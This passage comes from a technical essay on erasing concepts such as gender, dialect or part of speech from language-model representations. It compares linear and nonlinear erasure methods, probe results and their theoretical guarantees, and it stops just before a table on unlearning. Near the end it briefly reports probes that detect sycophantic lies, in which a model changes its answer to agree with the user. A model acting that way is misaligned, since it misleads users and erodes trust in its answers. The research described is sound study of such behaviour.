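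That is plausible, but the vectors differ in other ways. BERT's come from a single special position in the text, while the other models' are averages over all positions. Averaging alone can't explain the improvement, since GPT-2's vectors are also averages and did no better than BERT's. Length might explain it, since the vectors have 768 numbers in BERT and GPT-2, 2,048 in Llama and 4,096 in DeepSeek. Comparing models from one family, with their vectors reduced to the same length, would help separate the two explanations.

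### The same methods in a less favourable test

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) reports far worse results for some of the same methods. Pont and Garth reduced BERT's vectors to 128 principal components and used three text data sets: biographies of surgeons and nurses, tweets with and without mentions of other users, and toxic and non-toxic online comments. The concepts were, respectively, gender, dialect, and whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation.

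One kind of probe was a neural network with up to three hidden layers, trained for up to 200 passes through the data. The other was a pair of linear probes, one for each task label, with one used only on nurses and the other only on surgeons, for example. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two concept values. Chance is 50%.

| Edit | Biographies: nonlinear | Biographies: within task | Tweets: nonlinear | Tweets: within task | Comments: nonlinear | Comments: within task |
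|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.3 | 78.0 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 75.9 |
| LEACE | 99.0 | 97.5 | 77.6 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| LEOPARD | 99.0 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Obliviator | 96.7 | 93.2 | 75.0 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| KRaM | 88.3 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 61.8 | 55.7 | 61.4 |

Obliviator, which reached chance on biographies in its own paper, leaves gender 96.7% recoverable here. The most likely reason is how Pont and Garth chose settings. They kept only those that left an ordinary linear probe with a balanced accuracy below 55%, then picked the ones with the best task performance, which favours the mildest edit that defeats a linear probe. LEOPARD's task accuracy matches LEACE's to two decimal places on both the biographies and the comments, which suggests that the chosen version of LEOPARD did almost nothing beyond its initial linear step.

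So the table shows the results a practitioner might get by tuning a nonlinear method against a linear probe, not the limits of LEOPARD or Obliviator.

The within-task figures illustrate the warning in *Null It Out* about gender among the nurses. When the concept and the task are correlated, the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose that linear erasure has made the overall averages for men and women equal, and that men and women also have equal averages within each profession. The overall averages then differ by

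[P(nurse | woman) − P(nurse | man)] × (average for nurses − average for surgeons).

This product must be zero. Since the first factor is not zero, the two professions must have the same average. So if nurses and surgeons still have different averages after linear erasure, men and women must differ on average within at least one profession. A linear probe trained on that profession can then predict gender better than a constant guess.

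### Why the numbers differ so much

The choice of probe can matter more than the choice of erasure method. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues edited the vectors with a single large encoder. Their neural-network probes performed at chance, but an SVM with a Gaussian kernel was right about 80% of the time. After they used the eigenvalue step to reduce the dimension of the edited vectors, the same kind of neural network matched the SVM, so the edited vectors had still contained the information that the first networks failed to learn.

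Training time is another likely factor. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their probes at a low learning rate and stopped after 20 passes through the data. The GloVe training set has 10,777 words, so with batches of 512 a probe gets at most about 440 updates, compared with about 10,000 on the biographies. The GloVe probe still found gender after LEACE, but it could easily miss a fainter or more complicated pattern, so the 51.8% after LEOPARD is weaker evidence of erasure than it seems.

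Saillenfest and Lemberger also report the minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the concept labels, with a probe's help, to someone who already has the vectors. A longer description is supposed to indicate better erasure. A label with two values takes at most one bit without any probe, so the 100,000 biography labels they used should take at most 100 kilobits. They report 237 kilobits for FaRM and 192 for LEOPARD at rank 150. Above 100 kilobits, the probe is making the description longer, probably because it assigns high probability to wrong labels. FaRM's higher figure therefore doesn't show better erasure, and gender recovery was higher after FaRM (58.8%) than after LEOPARD (55.9%).

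Raw accuracies are also hard to interpret without the class balance. On the tweets that Saillenfest and Lemberger used, a probe that recovered dialect with 65% accuracy would be 15 points above guessing. In one of the sets that Akbari and colleagues used, 63% of the tweets are in Standard American English, so the same accuracy would be only 2 points above always guessing that dialect.

Finally, an erasure method can be overfitted to the probes that test it. The clearest case is erasure with a polynomial kernel, after which a probe with the same kernel scored 59% and one with a closely related kernel scored 98%. Obliviator's training objective uses a Gaussian kernel, as do seven of its ten probes, and the procedure continues until those probes are near chance. Akbari and colleagues partly address this by also testing random forests and a neural network with five hidden layers, which recovered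 less than the original ten probes.

### A missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested a projection from sufficient dimension reduction with strong nonlinear probes on a recent language model. The comparisons by Saillenfest and Lemberger, Akbari and colleagues, and Pont and Garth all leave out such projections. The closest result is SUP's 72.5% on GloVe, from an SVM trained on 1,000 words.

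The experiment would be fairly easy to run with a current open-weight model and the biographies. A researcher would compare five edits that each remove the same number of directions, q:

- projecting out the directions B that sufficient dimension reduction finds;
- projecting out ΣB;
- INLP, stopped after q directions;
- LEOPARD with rank p − q;
- projecting out q random directions, as a control.

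Raising q from 1 to several hundred would show how many directions each edit needs. At each value, the researcher would train neural networks, SVMs and tree-based classifiers on growing amounts of data, on the whole data set and within each occupation, and test the best one on held-out texts. If probes recover much less after projecting out ΣB than after projecting out B, the main fault is the one in SUP's theorem. If LEOPARD does much better than both, a good projection exists but sufficient dimension reduction has not found it.

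Estimation error would complicate the comparison. With 4,096-dimensional vectors and roughly 260,000 training biographies, the ratio of dimensions to texts is about the same as with 768 dimensions and 50,000 texts. In the earlier two-class example, that ratio let a probe reach 61%.

An artificial concept avoids this problem. The researcher picks a weighted sum of the model's real hidden-state coordinates and labels each text by whether the sum is above its median. B is then known exactly, and unlabelled text is enough to estimate Σ very accurately. After projecting out ΣB, nearly all of a probe's accuracy above 50% must come from nonlinear dependence between the removed and kept parts. Repeating this with random directions, and with directions that probes use for gender or dialect, would show whether the independence condition fails most badly for the directions that matter for erasure.

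## Can nonlinear methods give the guarantee?

Nonlinear methods cannot give the guarantee for representations that people want to keep using. They hide a concept from probes much better than projections do, but their theorems either assume that the trained output is independent of the concept or limit only what certain predictors can do with the remaining dependence. A guarantee is possible when the edited representation takes only a few distinct values, but such a representation is far less useful.

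### Sufficient functions

Nothing in the idea of sufficiency requires weighted sums. A function T(X) is sufficient if the concept Z is independent of X given T(X). *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* (2014) gives an example in which the outcome depends on X only through

X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + exp(X₄).

A linear method needs four directions here, but this one function is sufficient. Any increasing transformation of it is also sufficient, which makes the function harder to interpret than a direction.

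*A general theory for nonlinear sufficient dimension reduction* (Lee, Li and Chiaromonte, 2013) replaces the subspace with a σ-field, which is roughly the set of yes/no questions about X whose answers follow from the values of the chosen functions. A smallest sufficient σ-field exists under a mild condition, which every concept with finitely many values meets, whereas a central subspace may not exist even for such a concept. For example, if the vectors lie on a circle and the concept is whether |X₁| exceeds |X₂|, there is no central subspace, but the answer to that question generates the smallest sufficient σ-field.

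Their proof also shows that T(X) is sufficient exactly when it determines the ratios between the class densities. For a binary concept, the smallest sufficient function is therefore P(Z = 1 | X), the output of an ideal classifier.

Lee and colleagues' estimator, generalised sliced inverse regression, looks for functions whose class averages differ most relative to their variance, and it doesn't need the linearity condition. *On Sharpened Convergence Rate of Generalized Sliced Inverse Regression* (2026) explains that it recovers the whole central σ-field if that σ-field is complete, meaning that the only function of the sufficient variables that averages zero for every concept value is the zero function. Binary concepts usually fail this condition, but the estimator still targets P(Z = 1 | X), which contains all the information X has about a binary Z. For a binary concept, nonlinear sufficient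 dimension reduction therefore amounts to training a good probabilistic classifier.

### No complement to keep

A projection removes some directions and keeps the perpendicular ones. A nonlinear function of X has no perpendicular directions, so it isn't obvious what to keep.

The complement of the functions of T(X) consists of all functions of X that average zero given T(X). These are uncorrelated with every function of T(X), but they can still reveal the concept. Suppose X is a single standard normal number and the concept is present when |X| exceeds 1. Then |X| is sufficient, and X averages zero for every value of |X|, so X itself belongs to the complement. Keeping the complement would therefore keep all the information in X, including whether the concept is present.

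Requiring independence from the concept does not uniquely define "everything else" either. Suppose X records two fair coin tosses, and the concept is the result of the first. The second toss is independent of the concept, and so is whether the two tosses match. Each recovers X when combined with the concept, so each could count as "everything else", but keeping both would reveal the concept.

Nonlinear methods therefore search directly for an edited representation V that is independent of the concept and useful for another purpose, such as predicting a task label or reconstructing X. They do this without defining a removed part.

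### Keeping what a task needs

Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, want V to contain everything X says about a task label Y while being independent of Z. They train a network to minimise

−α dCov²(V, Y) + (1 − α) dCov²(V, Z) + λ D(V, N(0, I)).

The first two terms reward dependence on the task and penalise dependence on the concept, and α sets the balance. D is the energy distance, which is zero only when two distributions are the same, so the last term pushes V towards a standard normal distribution. Without that term the network could lower the loss just by making V larger, because distance covariance grows with scale.

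The two aims generally conflict when Y and Z are related, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their Theorem 1 states that when Y and Z are independent, any V that is standard normal, sufficient for Y and independent of Z minimises the loss for every α. They conclude that both aims are achievable in this case. The argument contains two mistakes.

Such a V may not exist even when Y and Z are independent, although the proof assumes that it does. Let X be standard normal, let Y equal 1 with probability Φ(X), and let the concept Z be present when |X| exceeds 1. By symmetry, Y equals 1 half the time whether or not the concept is present, so Y and Z are independent. But any V that is sufficient for Y determines Φ(X), and therefore X and whether the concept is present.

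The proof also relies on a lemma that Zhou and colleagues take from a 2024 paper. According to this lemma, every standard normal V that is sufficient for Y has the largest possible distance covariance with Y. The lemma is false because distance covariance depends on how the values are arranged as well as on the information they carry. Let X be standard normal and let Y record whether X is positive. Choosing V = X gives a squared distance covariance of 0.234. A one-to-one rearrangement can move the positive values of X outside the range from −0.67 to 0.67 and the negative values inside it, while keeping the result standard normal. This new V still determines Y, but its squared distance covariance with Y is 0.071. If the concept is a coin toss unrelated to X, the new V satisfies both conditions of Theorem 1 but doesn't minimise the loss.

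Zhou and colleagues also give a linear example, in which X is normal with the identity as its covariance matrix. The task depends on the directions P and the concept on the directions Q, each set orthonormal. The solution is to keep

(I − QQ')P,

the part of the task directions that is perpendicular to the concept directions. This works because perpendicular weighted sums of such a vector are independent. It is the special case in which SUP's projection is also correct. In the earlier counterexample with two correlated coordinates, the formula would keep X₂, which still predicts the concept. The simulations that vary the balance between the two aims also draw X from uncorrelated normal coordinates.

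On BERT's vectors for biographies with gendered words removed, the method lowered the gap in true-positive rate between men and women from 16.3 to 12.7 points. Occupation accuracy fell only from 81.1% to 80.4%. SUP did worse on both measures, with a gap of 15.7 points and an accuracy of 79.3%.

The evidence for erasure itself is a two-dimensional map of the vectors. After the edit, male and female painters mix on the map, as do male and female accountants. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether a trained probe can still predict gender from the edited vectors. Like SUP's clustering test, the map can miss gender information that such a probe would find.

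### Keeping what reconstruction needs

Simai and colleagues need no task labels. Their encoder turns X into a code V of 512 numbers, and their decoder receives V together with the concept label and tries to reproduce X. They train both networks to minimise

E‖X − d(V, Z)‖² + λ HSIC(V, Z),

where d is the decoder. Since the decoder gets the label for free, V can drop the concept without making reconstruction harder.

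The theory starts from a model of the data,

X = f(W, Z),

where W is everything in the representation other than the concept, W is independent of Z, and f is an unknown one-to-one function. (Simai and colleagues write U for W and C for the concept.) Their Theorem 1 states that if reconstruction is perfect and V is independent of Z, then

I(X; V) = H(X | Z) = H(W),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. The theorem covers discrete variables, and its proof is short. Because V is computed from X and is independent of Z,

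I(X; V) = H(X | Z) − H(X | V, Z).

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. No representation independent of Z can do better, because entropy is never negative.

Simai and colleagues call the result perfect nonlinear guardedness. They define it as independence of V and Z, together with the property that no other independent encoding of X retains more information about X. The theorem assumes independence, so it proves only the second property. They acknowledge that their guarantees describe ideal representations, which training may not reach.

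They also prove that imperfect reconstruction still preserves most of W if small errors in X correspond to small errors in W. If the mean squared reconstruction error is ε, one can recover W from V and the concept with an error of at most L²ε, where L measures how sensitive W is to changes in X. This result doesn't involve independence, and no matching theorem bounds how much a probe can recover when V is only nearly independent of the concept.

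### Is anything else lost?

Even in the ideal case of "nothing else lost," recovering the remaining information may require the concept label. In the coin example, let W be the second toss and let V record whether the tosses match. V is independent of the concept, and V and the concept together reconstruct X, so Theorem 1 applies. But V alone gives no information about W, so it is useless to a classifier whose task depends on the second toss unless the classifier also receives the concept label.

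In a separate result about changing a concept's value, Simai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that W's distribution has no symmetries, so no relabelling of its values leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time satisfies this assumption, but a fair coin and all continuous distributions violate it. For example, if W is standard normal, an encoder could output W for women and −W for men. The code would be independent of gender and allow perfect reconstruction, but with equal numbers of men and women it would be uncorrelated with W. In practice, trained encoders evidently don't scramble W this much, since their codes still predict occupation well.

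The model of the data is also only approximately right. If f is one-to-one, X determines the concept exactly. This is nearly true of gender in the biographies, where probes reach 99%, but doubtful for dialect in tweets, where probes in earlier studies reached at most 88%. And W can't be independent of gender in the biographies, because W includes the person's occupation. Simai and colleagues note that without this independence, no method can both erase the concept and preserve all of W.

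They tested what happens then in a simulation. W consisted of three independent standard normal numbers, and the concept was the quartile of

αW₁ + √(1 − α²) × noise,

so it had four equally common values. At α = 0 the assumption holds, and at α = 1 the concept is a function of W₁. They generated 16-dimensional vectors from W and the concept and trained a new autoencoder for each of nine values of α. A neural-network probe on V stayed near 25%, the accuracy of guessing, throughout. W₂ and W₃ remained almost perfectly recoverable, while W₁ became harder to recover as α rose. The method therefore sacrificed the information that W shared with the concept and still erased the concept. But this was an easy test, because the vectors contained exact copies of just three hidden variables.

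The results on real biographies are strong. The table shows how much occupation accuracy the autoencoder and Obliviator retain at about the same level of gender recovery. The baseline for gender recovery is 53.7%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

| Model | Gender recovered (%) | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder (%) | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
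| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

For the upper BERT figure, Akbari and colleagues gave Obliviator task labels, which the autoencoder does not use. Without erasure, occupation accuracy is about 81% for BERT and 83% for Llama, so the Llama code loses very little accuracy, but gender can still be predicted from it 9 points more accurately than by guessing. Each autoencoder result is the best of five training runs, chosen by the difference between task accuracy and leakage, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

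Toxicity was harder to remove. Simai and colleagues passed Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states from the end of each prompt through the autoencoder and decoded them as non-toxic. New probes still predicted the original prompt's toxicity with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before the edit and 50% for guessing. A prompt's topic alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so removing much more information about toxicity would have meant removing information about the topic too.

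### Does training reach independence?

Simai and colleagues use probes and tests on held-out data to argue that their theoretical result carries over to practice. Their main probe is a network with five hidden layers, and they also tried a smaller network, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the biographies, the three additional probes recovered gender with 54% to 57% accuracy. On one set of tweets, where guessing gives 50%, the network scored 52.9% on dialect but the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

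They also ran a permutation test with HSIC on the two sets of tweets. For each sample size, they drew 20 separate samples and counted how often the test rejected independence at the 5% level. If V and the concept were independent, the test would reject about once in 20 samples.

| Tweets per sample | Mention data: rejections out of 20 | Sentiment data: rejections out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
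| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

Simai and colleagues point out that detecting the remaining dependence takes thousands of tweets, while the test rejected independence for the unedited vectors every time, even with 1,000. HSIC also fell by a factor of at least 67. This is good evidence that the dependence is now much weaker. But the rejections that remain show that the theorem's main assumption is false for these codes. If the codes were independent of dialect, the chance of ten or more rejections in 20 tests would be about one in 100 million. The test may also fail to detect some of the dependence, as HSIC can with vectors this long.

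A small HSIC doesn't guarantee that little information remains, either. Simai and colleagues prove this themselves when they criticise Obliviator for using HSIC to decide what to preserve. If the kernel stays fixed, multiplying V by a small constant brings its HSIC with X close to zero without removing any information. The same argument applies to HSIC as a measure of erasure, unless the HSIC is exactly zero.

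To stop the encoder from shrinking its codes in this way, they divide each code by its length before computing the penalty. But the penalty then ignores any difference in length between the classes. A probe that received the codes at their original length could use that difference, so the probes are the main protection against this kind of leak.

### From leftover dependence to a limit on predictors

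*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses distance covariance to bound how much a predictor can exploit any dependence on the concept that remains after training. The method trains an encoder together with a task classifier and penalizes the distance covariance between the encoder's output V and the concept.

Suppose V is bounded and the concept is present in a share π of the population. Their Theorem 4.16 states that for every predictor h whose complexity is at most M,

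|E[h(V) | Z = 1] − E[h(V) | Z = 0]| ≤ M dCov(V, Z) / (2π(1 − π)),

where dCov is the square root of the squared distance covariance. The bound holds for all such predictors at once, including ones that someone trains later. It gets weaker when one group is rare.

Here M limits the predictor's norm in the function space associated with distance covariance. If V is a single number, M² is the integral of the squared slope of h, so steep predictors have a large M. For example, the two equally common classes N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) are unbounded but still satisfy the inequality. Their distance covariance is 0.258, so the bound is 0.52M. Let h be 0 when |V| is below 1, rise linearly to 1 at |V| = 2, and stay there. Then M is √2 and the bound is 0.73, while the true difference between the groups is 0.47. The bound is therefore informative for this gradual predictor. If h instead rises from 0 to 1 over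 a distance of 0.01, the bound is 7.3, which is uninformative because the difference can't exceed 1.

A predictor that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite M. Shi and colleagues handle such hard decisions by adding a term for the error of approximating them with a smoother predictor. The longer the vector, the more derivatives h needs for M to be finite. A vector of p numbers requires roughly (p + 1)/2, which is about 384 for BERT. ReLU networks have kinks where the first derivative jumps, so the theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary neural-network probes.

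The bound also depends on the true distance covariance of the trained representation, which Shi and colleagues bound by comparing the trained encoder with the best possible encoder for the chosen balance of accuracy and fairness. They assume that this ideal encoder is smooth and unique apart from rotations, reflections and shifts, that the loss rises at least at some minimum rate with distance from it, and that training finds the best available network. They acknowledge that gradient descent may not find that network. With unlimited data, the bound approaches the dependence of the ideal encoder, which need not be zero.

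With realistic amounts of data, the bound is extremely loose. The excess loss shrinks at the rate

n^(−β/(2β + p)),

apart from logarithmic factors, where β describes how smooth the ideal functions are. Zhou and colleagues prove the same rate for their method. With β = 2 and p = 768, halving this bound takes about 10^116 times as much data. Training may do far better than the bound suggests, for instance if the vectors lie close to a surface with few dimensions, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

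In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues penalised dependence within each task label, not overall. On the MOJI tweets, this lowered the true-positive gap from 39.0 to 10.5 points and raised sentiment accuracy from 71.2% to 74.6%. On the biographies, the gap fell from 15.6 to 9.0 points, and occupation accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. When they discarded the classifier and trained a new one without a fairness penalty, each gap rose by only about half a point.

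That is useful for reusing the vectors for the same task, but it doesn't test erasure. Because dialect and sentiment are strongly linked in the MOJI training data, a representation could be independent of dialect within each sentiment and still reveal dialect through sentiment. The new classifier also predicts the task label rather than the concept. Shi and colleagues make clear that the experiment doesn't evaluate the numerical bound in their theorem.

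### A limit on every predictor

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim for a guarantee that covers every possible predictor, however complex. For yes/no predictions, they measure how much the share of positive predictions differs between the groups. If this difference is at most ε for every predictor, no probe can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + ε)/2, which would be the upper limit that erasure needs.

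Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, trains an encoder on one part of the data, then trains an adversary to recover the concept from the encoder's output. On the rest of the data, it measures how much the adversary's predictions differ between the groups and computes a confidence interval for that difference. If the upper end of the interval is below the user's chosen threshold, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. In their experiments on three data sets, FRG kept unfairness within the chosen limits across a range of predictors and tasks.

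The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained network that only approximates it. The confidence level therefore covers the sampling error in measuring one adversary, but not the risk that a better one exists. Luo and colleagues considered theoretical upper bounds that don't depend on an adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

One way to avoid this assumption is to restrict the encoder. Shi and colleagues describe FARE, a method from 2023, as providing certificates for restricted encoders from finite samples. A restriction can help by limiting the number of different guessing rules a probe can use. Suppose an encoder assigns each text to one of 50 cells and releases only the cell number. A probe can then only choose the cells for which it guesses that the concept is present. There are 2^50 ways to choose them, and standard inequalities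 can cover all of them at once.

With 50,000 new texts from each class, the analyst can be 95% confident that, for every choice of cells, the true difference between the classes is at most 3.9 percentage points above the largest difference measured on those texts. If the largest measured difference is 2 points, then at the same confidence no probe of any kind can have a balanced accuracy above 53%. This guarantee requires only that the texts are independent random draws from the population of interest and that the analyst fixed the encoder before seeing them.

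However, 50 cells can hold at most 5.6 bits of information about each text. That is enough to identify one of the 28 occupations in the biographies, which takes at most 4.8 bits, but far too little for a general-purpose representation.

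## If one layer passes, has the model lost the concept?

The model may still have the concept even if one layer passes. If the kept part of a vector is independent of the concept, nothing computed from that part alone can recover the concept. But later layers also use the vectors of other words, and the independence holds only for the kind of texts and the labels that the analyst used. The weights that let the model write about the concept also stay the same.

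### Recovery from other positions

If an edit removes grammatical number from the vector for "walk" in the sentence "The kids walk the dog", the next layer can restore it. Attention, which moves information between positions, can copy the fact that the subject is plural from the vector for "kids" back into the vector for "walk".

Editing every position doesn't always remove the concept from the model, even if each edited vector is independent of the concept. As in the earlier coin-toss example, two vectors can determine the concept together even when neither contains any information about it alone, and a later layer can use both.

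Linear erasure doesn't have this weakness. If the class averages are equal at every position, they are also equal for the vector made by joining all the positions, so no linear probe on the whole text can beat a constant guess. But the next layer is nonlinear and can make the averages differ again.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much part-of-speech information BERT recovers after it is removed at one layer. They removed the information with INLP, let the model continue, and trained new probes on the later layers. These probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual when the removal was at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate when it was at a higher layer.

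The experiment doesn't show where the information came from. INLP leaves nonlinear traces at the same position, and the edit skipped BERT's special tokens, which attention can also read. The word's identity probably helped, since most words have one usual tag. With each word masked, so that BERT had to infer its tag from context, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy after removal at the second layer.

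### Scrubbing every layer

For linear erasure there is a known answer, concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE*. It edits every layer in sequence:

1. Compute the first layer's input vectors for a large sample of labelled text.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and edit them.
3. Run the layer on the edited vectors.
4. Fit a new edit to the result, and continue to the last layer.

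Fitting all the edits to the original model and then applying them together could fail, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers produce. INLP is unsuitable for editing several layers because it removes so much that the model's output becomes gibberish.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech tags from seven language models. They fitted the edits on about 4.2 million word fragments and tested them on as many again. The table shows each edited model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL is an older linear method that ignores correlations between coordinates. The last column is for a rule that uses only the frequency of each word fragment.

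| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

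Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models evidently rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. It is less clear how heavily they rely on this information, because scrubbing must have disrupted other things too. After LEACE, three of the Pythia models did worse than the frequency rule, and a model that had lost only parts of speech should be able to match that rule.

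The guarantee also doesn't show that the model has lost parts of speech. Each vector is guarded only against its own word's part-of-speech tag, so the vector for "walk" may still encode that the previous word was a noun. The edit changes only the normalised copy of the vector that a layer reads. The residual stream keeps the original, so a probe there could still find the tags.

Researchers have since used scrubbing to study how models work. For example, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies it to translation and semantic parsing models to see how much their predictions depend on syntactic features.

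### What full erasure would need

In principle, editing a single layer could fully erase the concept. If the vectors at all positions were jointly independent of the concept, then by the data processing inequality, everything later layers compute from them would be too. But the edit would have to handle all the vectors in the text together. For 1,000 word fragments with 4,096 numbers each, that is about 4 million numbers. Even the length of the text could reveal the concept, for instance if biographies of women tended to be longer.

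*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a perfect edit as one that maps each concept group separately onto the same distribution. Suppose a representation is 1 or 2 for women and 3 or 4 for men, with equal probability. Mapping 1 and 3 to one new value, and 2 and 4 to another, hides gender completely and keeps the bit of information that separates the two values within each group.

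To do this for a language model, the analyst would need to know the distribution of the 4 million numbers in each group, and to know or infer which group each new text belongs to before editing it. The later layers would also have to process vectors unlike those they were trained on. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every nonlinear attacker without destroying the representation is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

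Current tests cover much less. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear erasure method, tests 13 families of language models and three concepts, but edits only the middle layer of each model. It measures leakage on held-out texts from the same data sets, so it doesn't show how much would leak with other kinds of text.

### Changing the texts

Suppose the kept part is a single yes/no feature, and men and women each write half of the texts on every topic. The table shows how often the feature is present.

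| Texts | Women's texts | Men's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 20% |
| Cooking | 20% | 80% |
| Half sports, half cooking | 50% | 50% |
| 90% sports, 10% cooking | 74% | 26% |

In the even mix, the two correlations cancel, and the feature is independent of gender. After the same edit in a mix where 90% of texts are about sports, a probe can guess gender with 74% accuracy. Someone who knows each text's topic can reach 80% in either mix.

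A change in class proportions alone does not restore the link between the feature and gender. If women's share of the texts rises from 50% to 90%, but each group writes the same kinds of text as before, the feature still appears in half of each group's texts. The link returns if men start writing 80% of their texts about sports while women still divide theirs evenly. The feature then appears in 32% of men's texts and 50% of women's.

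*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (2024) distinguishes changes in the inputs, such as a new mix of topics, from changes in how a sensitive attribute relates to another label. For the feature in this example to reveal nothing about gender under any change of either kind, it would have to be equally common in all four combinations of gender and topic. It would then reveal nothing about topic either.

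*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) hypothesizes that the value of fair representations under distribution shift depends on what caused the bias in the training data.

Similar cancellation occurs in real data. In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same vectors they then attacked, so the overall averages for patients with and without a chest tube were exactly equal. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis could still tell the patients apart slightly, ranking a patient with a tube above one without in 56% of pairs in one diagnosis group and 53% in the other, where guessing gives 50%. Equalising the averages within each diagnosis instead brought these figures to 50% and 48%, but that edit deliberately keeps the overall link between tube and diagnosis.

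*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the edit removes exactly the right coordinate, but a verb's number can still be recovered. One coordinate records whether the verb is singular or plural, and another records which verb it is. In the sampled text, "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, as "goes", so the second coordinate still determines the number after the first is removed. If both verbs were plural equally often in the sample, the same edit would erase number completely.

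Guerner and colleagues therefore judge edits under an artificial distribution in which the removed and kept parts are independent. This is a reasonable way to study which part of a vector a model uses for a concept, but it assumes the condition missing from SUP's theorem, so a good score doesn't limit what a probe can recover from real text.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for a large language model in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, as if the model had a single direction for truth. But when they used LEACE to erase truth from one type, probes on that type fell to chance, while new probes for each of the other types still worked perfectly. An analyst who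 erased truth from logical statements and tested only those could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the difference between true and false.

### Changing the labels

Erasure also depends on how the concept is defined. In SUP's word-vector experiments, the gender labels came from similarity to "he" and "she". *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses five words of each gender, such as "she" and "girl" or "he" and "boy", and classifies a concept as female if it is more similar on average to the female words. The difference averages 0.073 for female-labelled concepts but is as small as 0.003 for some, so a slightly different word list could easily reverse their labels.

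*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) found that even a word and its plural can get opposite labels when their vectors are similar. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) cites Antoniak and Mimno's study of 178 gendered word pairs, which found that the choice of pair could greatly change the measured bias.

These labels are unusually easy to erase because they depend on the sign of one known weighted sum. But erasing one list's labels doesn't necessarily erase another's. Suppose word vectors are normal with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and two lists give directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Their labels agree for about 80% of words. Projecting out the first direction fully erases the first set of labels, but a probe can still recover the second set with 70% accuracy.

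### Training the model further

Whether later training can undo an edit depends on which layers it changes. If the representations at all positions are jointly independent of the concept at the edited layer, retraining only the layers above it cannot bring back information about a text's label, because those layers receive none. Linear erasure does not guarantee this, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training could get around scrubbing by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

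Retraining the layers below the edit changes the vectors that the edit was fitted to. In the earlier example with two classes 4 standard deviations apart, if retraining turned the concept's direction by 10 degrees, a probe could reach 64% accuracy after the old projection.

Training moves such directions in practice. Ying and colleagues tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The probes ranked a lie and an honest answer correctly 74% of the time in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 62% of the time in the chat version, which had received further training. They didn't test whether an eraser fitted to the base version still works on the chat version, but the result is a good reason to repeat the checking procedure after every update.

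### Losing the ability to produce a concept

Erasing a concept from representations is different from removing knowledge from a model's weights. A model that receives biographies with gender fully erased can still write about women, because its weights are unchanged. Conversely, a model that can no longer answer questions about Harry Potter may still compute vectors from which a probe can recognise texts about him. In the second case, the concept is a body of facts rather than a label on each text, so statistical independence isn't the relevant standard.

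Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested removing 18 subjects, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from models' weights. Multiple-choice questions measured whether a model could recognise the right answer, and open-ended questions measured whether it could produce the answer itself. They then fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the subject and repeated the multiple-choice test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions gives 25%.

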